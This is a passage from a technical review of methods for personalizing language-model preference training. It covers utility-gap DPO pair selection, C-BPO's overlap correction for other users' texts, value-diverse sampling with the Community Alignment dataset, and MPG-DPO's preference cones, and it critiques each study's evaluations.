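The argument also applies only to a small step at the start of training, while the experiments run for five passes through the data. Picking a pair from a pool for its large utility gap biases the estimate of the utility gradient, because the pair is not a random sample. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe their analysis as local.

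### What the utility-gap experiments found

The method samples ten responses from a supervised model and scores each one. The simple version pairs the best response with the worst, since their scores differ most. A second version multiplies each pair's score gap by σ(−ẑ), where ẑ is the pair's margin under an earlier or auxiliary model. This gives more weight to pairs that that model ranks wrongly.

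Jin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the writing of users with long histories and included some of each user's earlier texts in the prompt. The utility was the ROUGE overlap with what the user actually wrote. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100.

| Training method | Abstracts | Product reviews | News headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.1 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
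| Supervised, with an adapter per user | 37.5 | 46.0 | 22.7 | 33.9 |
| DPO, user's text over a base-model response | 24.9 | 32.7 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DPO with CoPE's pairs | 23.6 | 39.2 | 11.2 | 34.1 |
| DPO with DICE's pairs | 41.7 | 46.4 | 19.6 | 33.9 |
| DPO, largest utility gap | 44.8 | 49.6 | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| DPO, utility gap weighted by error | 44.8 | 49.9 | 26.4 | 38.6 |

CoPE and DICE sample candidate responses and select pairs by implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised the probability of each response. That increase may have little to do with what the user wants.

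The weighted version beat the best alternative by 7% to 17%, or about 11% on average. But only the weighted and simple versions used ROUGE to select pairs, and the results were also scored with ROUGE. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training towards a measure improves scores on that measure, but much weaker evidence that users would prefer the texts. On METEOR, another measure of overlap, ordinary DPO scored higher on book reviews (31.4 against 29.9). GPT-5 rated the weighted version's abstracts closest to the real ones on average, but it judged only five examples, which is too few to be conclusive.

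The results for ordinary DPO show that a wide utility gap is not enough to make a pair useful. DPO's chosen response was the user's own text, which has a perfect ROUGE score, so no other chosen response could give a wider gap. These pairs still did far worse than pairs of sampled responses on all four tasks. The derivation of the utility-gap rule assumes that both responses come from the reference policy, so the rule may work only among responses that the model was reasonably likely to write. Cai and colleagues' finding that gibberish added almost nothing as a rejected response is consistent with this.

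Further tests showed no clear advantage in building new pairs after each pass through the data. Adding a separate adapter for each user lowered the weighted version's scores, for example from 44.8 to 39.1 on abstracts. Jin and colleagues suggest that each user had too little data for this extra training.

A pair with a large utility gap may teach the model only what everybody wants, because an incoherent abstract has a low utility for every author. ROUGE can't reveal this limitation of the rule. To teach the model one user's particular preferences, a developer needs pairs on which that user's utility gap differs from other people's.

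### Other people's writing as a contrast

Other users' texts are an obvious source of such differences. On book reviews, ordinary DPO's score rose from 33.2 to 36.0 when the rejected responses were other people's reviews instead of the base model's responses. P-CHECK, which Jin and colleagues cite as another approach, contrasts responses across users to build checklists of what a particular user values.

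Two people seldom write in response to the same prompt, though, so their texts rarely form a natural pair. KTO and BCO do not need pairs because they train on single responses marked as good or bad. They compare a response's implicit reward, r = β log(π/π_ref), with a reference point δ. In BCO, the loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a good response and −log σ(δ − r) for a bad one, where δ is halfway between the average rewards of the two groups.

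Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt this approach by marking the target user's texts as good and other people's as bad. But other people's texts mostly have qualities the user wants too. Another researcher's abstract, like the target user's, states a problem, describes a method and uses correct grammar, so training the model to avoid the whole text can make it worse at these things.

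Their method, C-BPO, treats other people's texts as a mixture. A share α represents what the target user might also have written, and only the rest counts as a real contrast. The loss for the bad texts becomes

[average bad-text loss on other people's texts − α · average bad-text loss on the user's texts] / (1 − α)

The bad-text loss is −log σ(δ − r), regardless of who wrote the text. The subtraction removes the estimated contribution of the overlap. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for reversed choices has the same form.

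Suppose all the texts share a feature, such as the usual order of an abstract, and the user's texts have an implicit reward 0.5 above the reference point while everyone else's are 0.5 below it. Without the correction, the user's texts push the shared feature up by 0.38 and the others push it down by 0.38, so the two cancel. With α at 0.3, the upward push is 0.64 and the downward push 0.54, a net push of +0.10. At the start of training, when every text is at the reference point, the correction only makes the whole update larger.

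The method also sets the corrected loss to zero whenever it would become negative. In this example, that happens once the two groups are about 0.8 above and below the reference point, and from then on training only raises the user's own texts. This limit is probably a large part of why the method protects shared features.

To estimate α, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to recognise the user's texts from their embeddings. They then divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on the user's held-out texts. If these averages are 0.24 and 0.80, α is 0.3. The estimate could be misleading if the classifier recognises the user's subject instead of their style. A chemist and a historian might write in a similar style, but a classifier could easily tell their abstracts apart by subject.

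### How well the overlap correction works

Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on five writing tasks with Mistral 7B. They trained an adapter for each user, using equal amounts of text from that user and from other people. Their version of CoPE also trains an adapter for each user, using DPO with rejected responses sampled from the model. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100.

| Training method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
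|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with an adapter per user | 37.8 | 31.9 | 27.8 | 20.3 | 51.0 |
| KTO | 37.0 | 29.8 | 26.9 | 19.1 | 49.1 |
| BCO | 37.3 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 19.7 | 50.7 |
| CoPE | 39.2 | 33.5 | 28.1 | 20.5 | 51.9 |
| C-BPO | 39.8 | 35.3 | 29.1 | 21.5 | 53.9 |

KTO and BCO scored below supervised fine-tuning on every task, as expected if other people's texts are poor negative examples. C-BPO scored highest with one exception: CoPE did slightly better on Reddit posts by ROUGE-L, which measures longer matching sequences. Elsewhere, C-BPO led CoPE by only 0.6 to 2.0 points. Unlike GAP-DPO, C-BPO does not use ROUGE to build its training data, so these scores are a fairer test of C-BPO. Its gain over BCO may not come entirely from the overlap correction, because C-BPO also tracks the reference point differently.

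CoPE outperformed supervised fine-tuning here but usually did worse than it in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Their main test used only CoPE's rule for selecting pairs, because training every user separately would have required too many resources. The rule still did worse than supervised fine-tuning when they added adapters for each user. The two studies used different models and training settings, so CoPE's results seem to depend heavily on how researchers implement it.

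Further tests support the idea that overlap causes the problem. KTO and BCO did worse when the other people's texts closely resembled the user's, while C-BPO still improved on supervised fine-tuning. Its advantage was largest when the texts were very different, and the best value of α was higher for similar texts than for different ones. Ma and colleagues also found that BCO considerably lowered the probability of texts by similar users, and that C-BPO lowered it less.

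With less than half of the target user's history, using 1.5 times as much text from other people as from the target user gave worse results than using equal amounts. The target users averaged 261 to 1,297 past texts, depending on the task, far more than most services would have for a new user. C-BPO also needs access to other people's raw texts, which Ma and colleagues recognise as a privacy risk.

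### When the candidates are all alike

Methods that select from sampled responses can only use the differences that the samples contain. If a model always writes long answers, no selection rule can find a short one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) investigated whether sampled responses similarly lack the differences found in people's values.

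One survey covered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose between four responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Most sets of responses varied along one of two dimensions from research on global values. The first runs from traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the second from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on self-expression. Each set had a response from each end of the dimension, a balanced response, and the default response of Llama-3.3-70B.

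People's choices covered the whole range within every country. In English, all 21 language models in the study gave mostly secular and self-expressive responses, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. Four responses sampled from a model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival response 30% of the time. If every sample had the same chance of being traditional, a developer would need about 17 samples for an even chance of getting one. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because a model can vary its words without varying the values it expresses.

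The 41% figure probably overstates how poorly the models serve people, because it leaves out every case in which someone picked the default Llama response. Americans did so 61% of the time and Indians 35%. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, a typical American's score on each would rest on only about three choices. With so few choices, 74% of people would score away from the midpoint even if they picked at random from the other three responses, so some of the variety in the survey could be chance. Checking whether each person's choices are consistent would show how much of it reflects lasting differences.

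### Asking for different responses

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They implement this by asking one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, so it can take earlier responses into account when writing later ones. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

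To test the effect on training, they built three datasets from the same PRISM prompts. One contained independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, another kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used Llama's deliberately varied responses. In each dataset, GPT-4o chose the response that best expressed a given value. They then trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. They also tried putting ten examples in the prompt without training.

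Models trained on independently sampled responses expressed the target value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance. Training on the varied responses raised this to around 70–90%. Varied responses from a single model also worked much better than independent samples from 21 models. The method helped even with secular and self-expressive values, which the models already favoured, because models can't learn to prefer secular responses when the alternatives are secular too.

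GPT-4o both labelled the comparisons and scored the trained models, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would like the results. When checked against 120 hand-labelled comparisons, its labels matched 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other. Using the same judge throughout is still a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the candidates, and the improvement is too large to dismiss. It's harder to tell whether people care about the differences the prompt produces. The popularity of Llama's default response suggests that many would rather have an ordinary answer than one written to express a particular value.

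### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, with choices from real people.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People choosing | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Typical comparisons per person (median) | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
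| Choices linked to each person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts that at least ten people judged | None | None | 2,582 |

For the first prompt of each conversation, people chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default response. They explained 44% of their choices, for example by praising a response for its measured advice.

The dataset therefore has the linked choices that EM-DPO needs, the overlapping judgments that PReF needs, and favourites chosen from four responses instead of two. MixDPO's test on this dataset used few of these advantages because the test did not identify who made each choice.

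### Avoiding questions with known answers

Comparing responses, even varied ones, can waste a user's time if the user's earlier choices already show which one they would prefer. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents MPG-DPO, a method meant to avoid such comparisons. Automatic tools score each response on several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the user's past choices show how the user weighs these qualities against each other.

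Suppose a user chose a program that was two points more accurate but one point less clear than the alternative, and later chose the clearer of two equally accurate programs. If the user's reward is a weighted sum of the scores, any sum of non-negative multiples of these two differences must also be an improvement. The set of all such sums is called the preference cone. It includes a gain of four points in accuracy with a loss of one point in clarity, so there is no need to ask the user about that trade. The two choices don't determine whether one extra point of accuracy is worth losing two points of clarity, so that comparison is worth asking about.

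In each round, the method generates several responses, uses the cone to remove any that another response clearly beats, and picks the pair with the strongest case for preferring each response over the other. The user's choice then updates both the cone and the policy. PReF also selects its questions, but it does so based only on uncertainty.

If a user mistakenly picks the response they like less early on, a preference cone can treat an open question as settled. MPG-DPO discards a new choice only if it clearly contradicts every rule derived from the earlier ones, so it can easily keep a mistaken choice.

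Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of questions involving a response that the cone already rules out falls towards zero over time. But "ruled out" here depends on the estimated cone, not the user's true preferences, so the theorem would hold equally well for a wrong cone. A developer could guard against this by occasionally including a ruled-out response in a question and checking whether the user's answer agrees with the cone. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also report that MPG-DPO outperforms other methods given the same number of questions.
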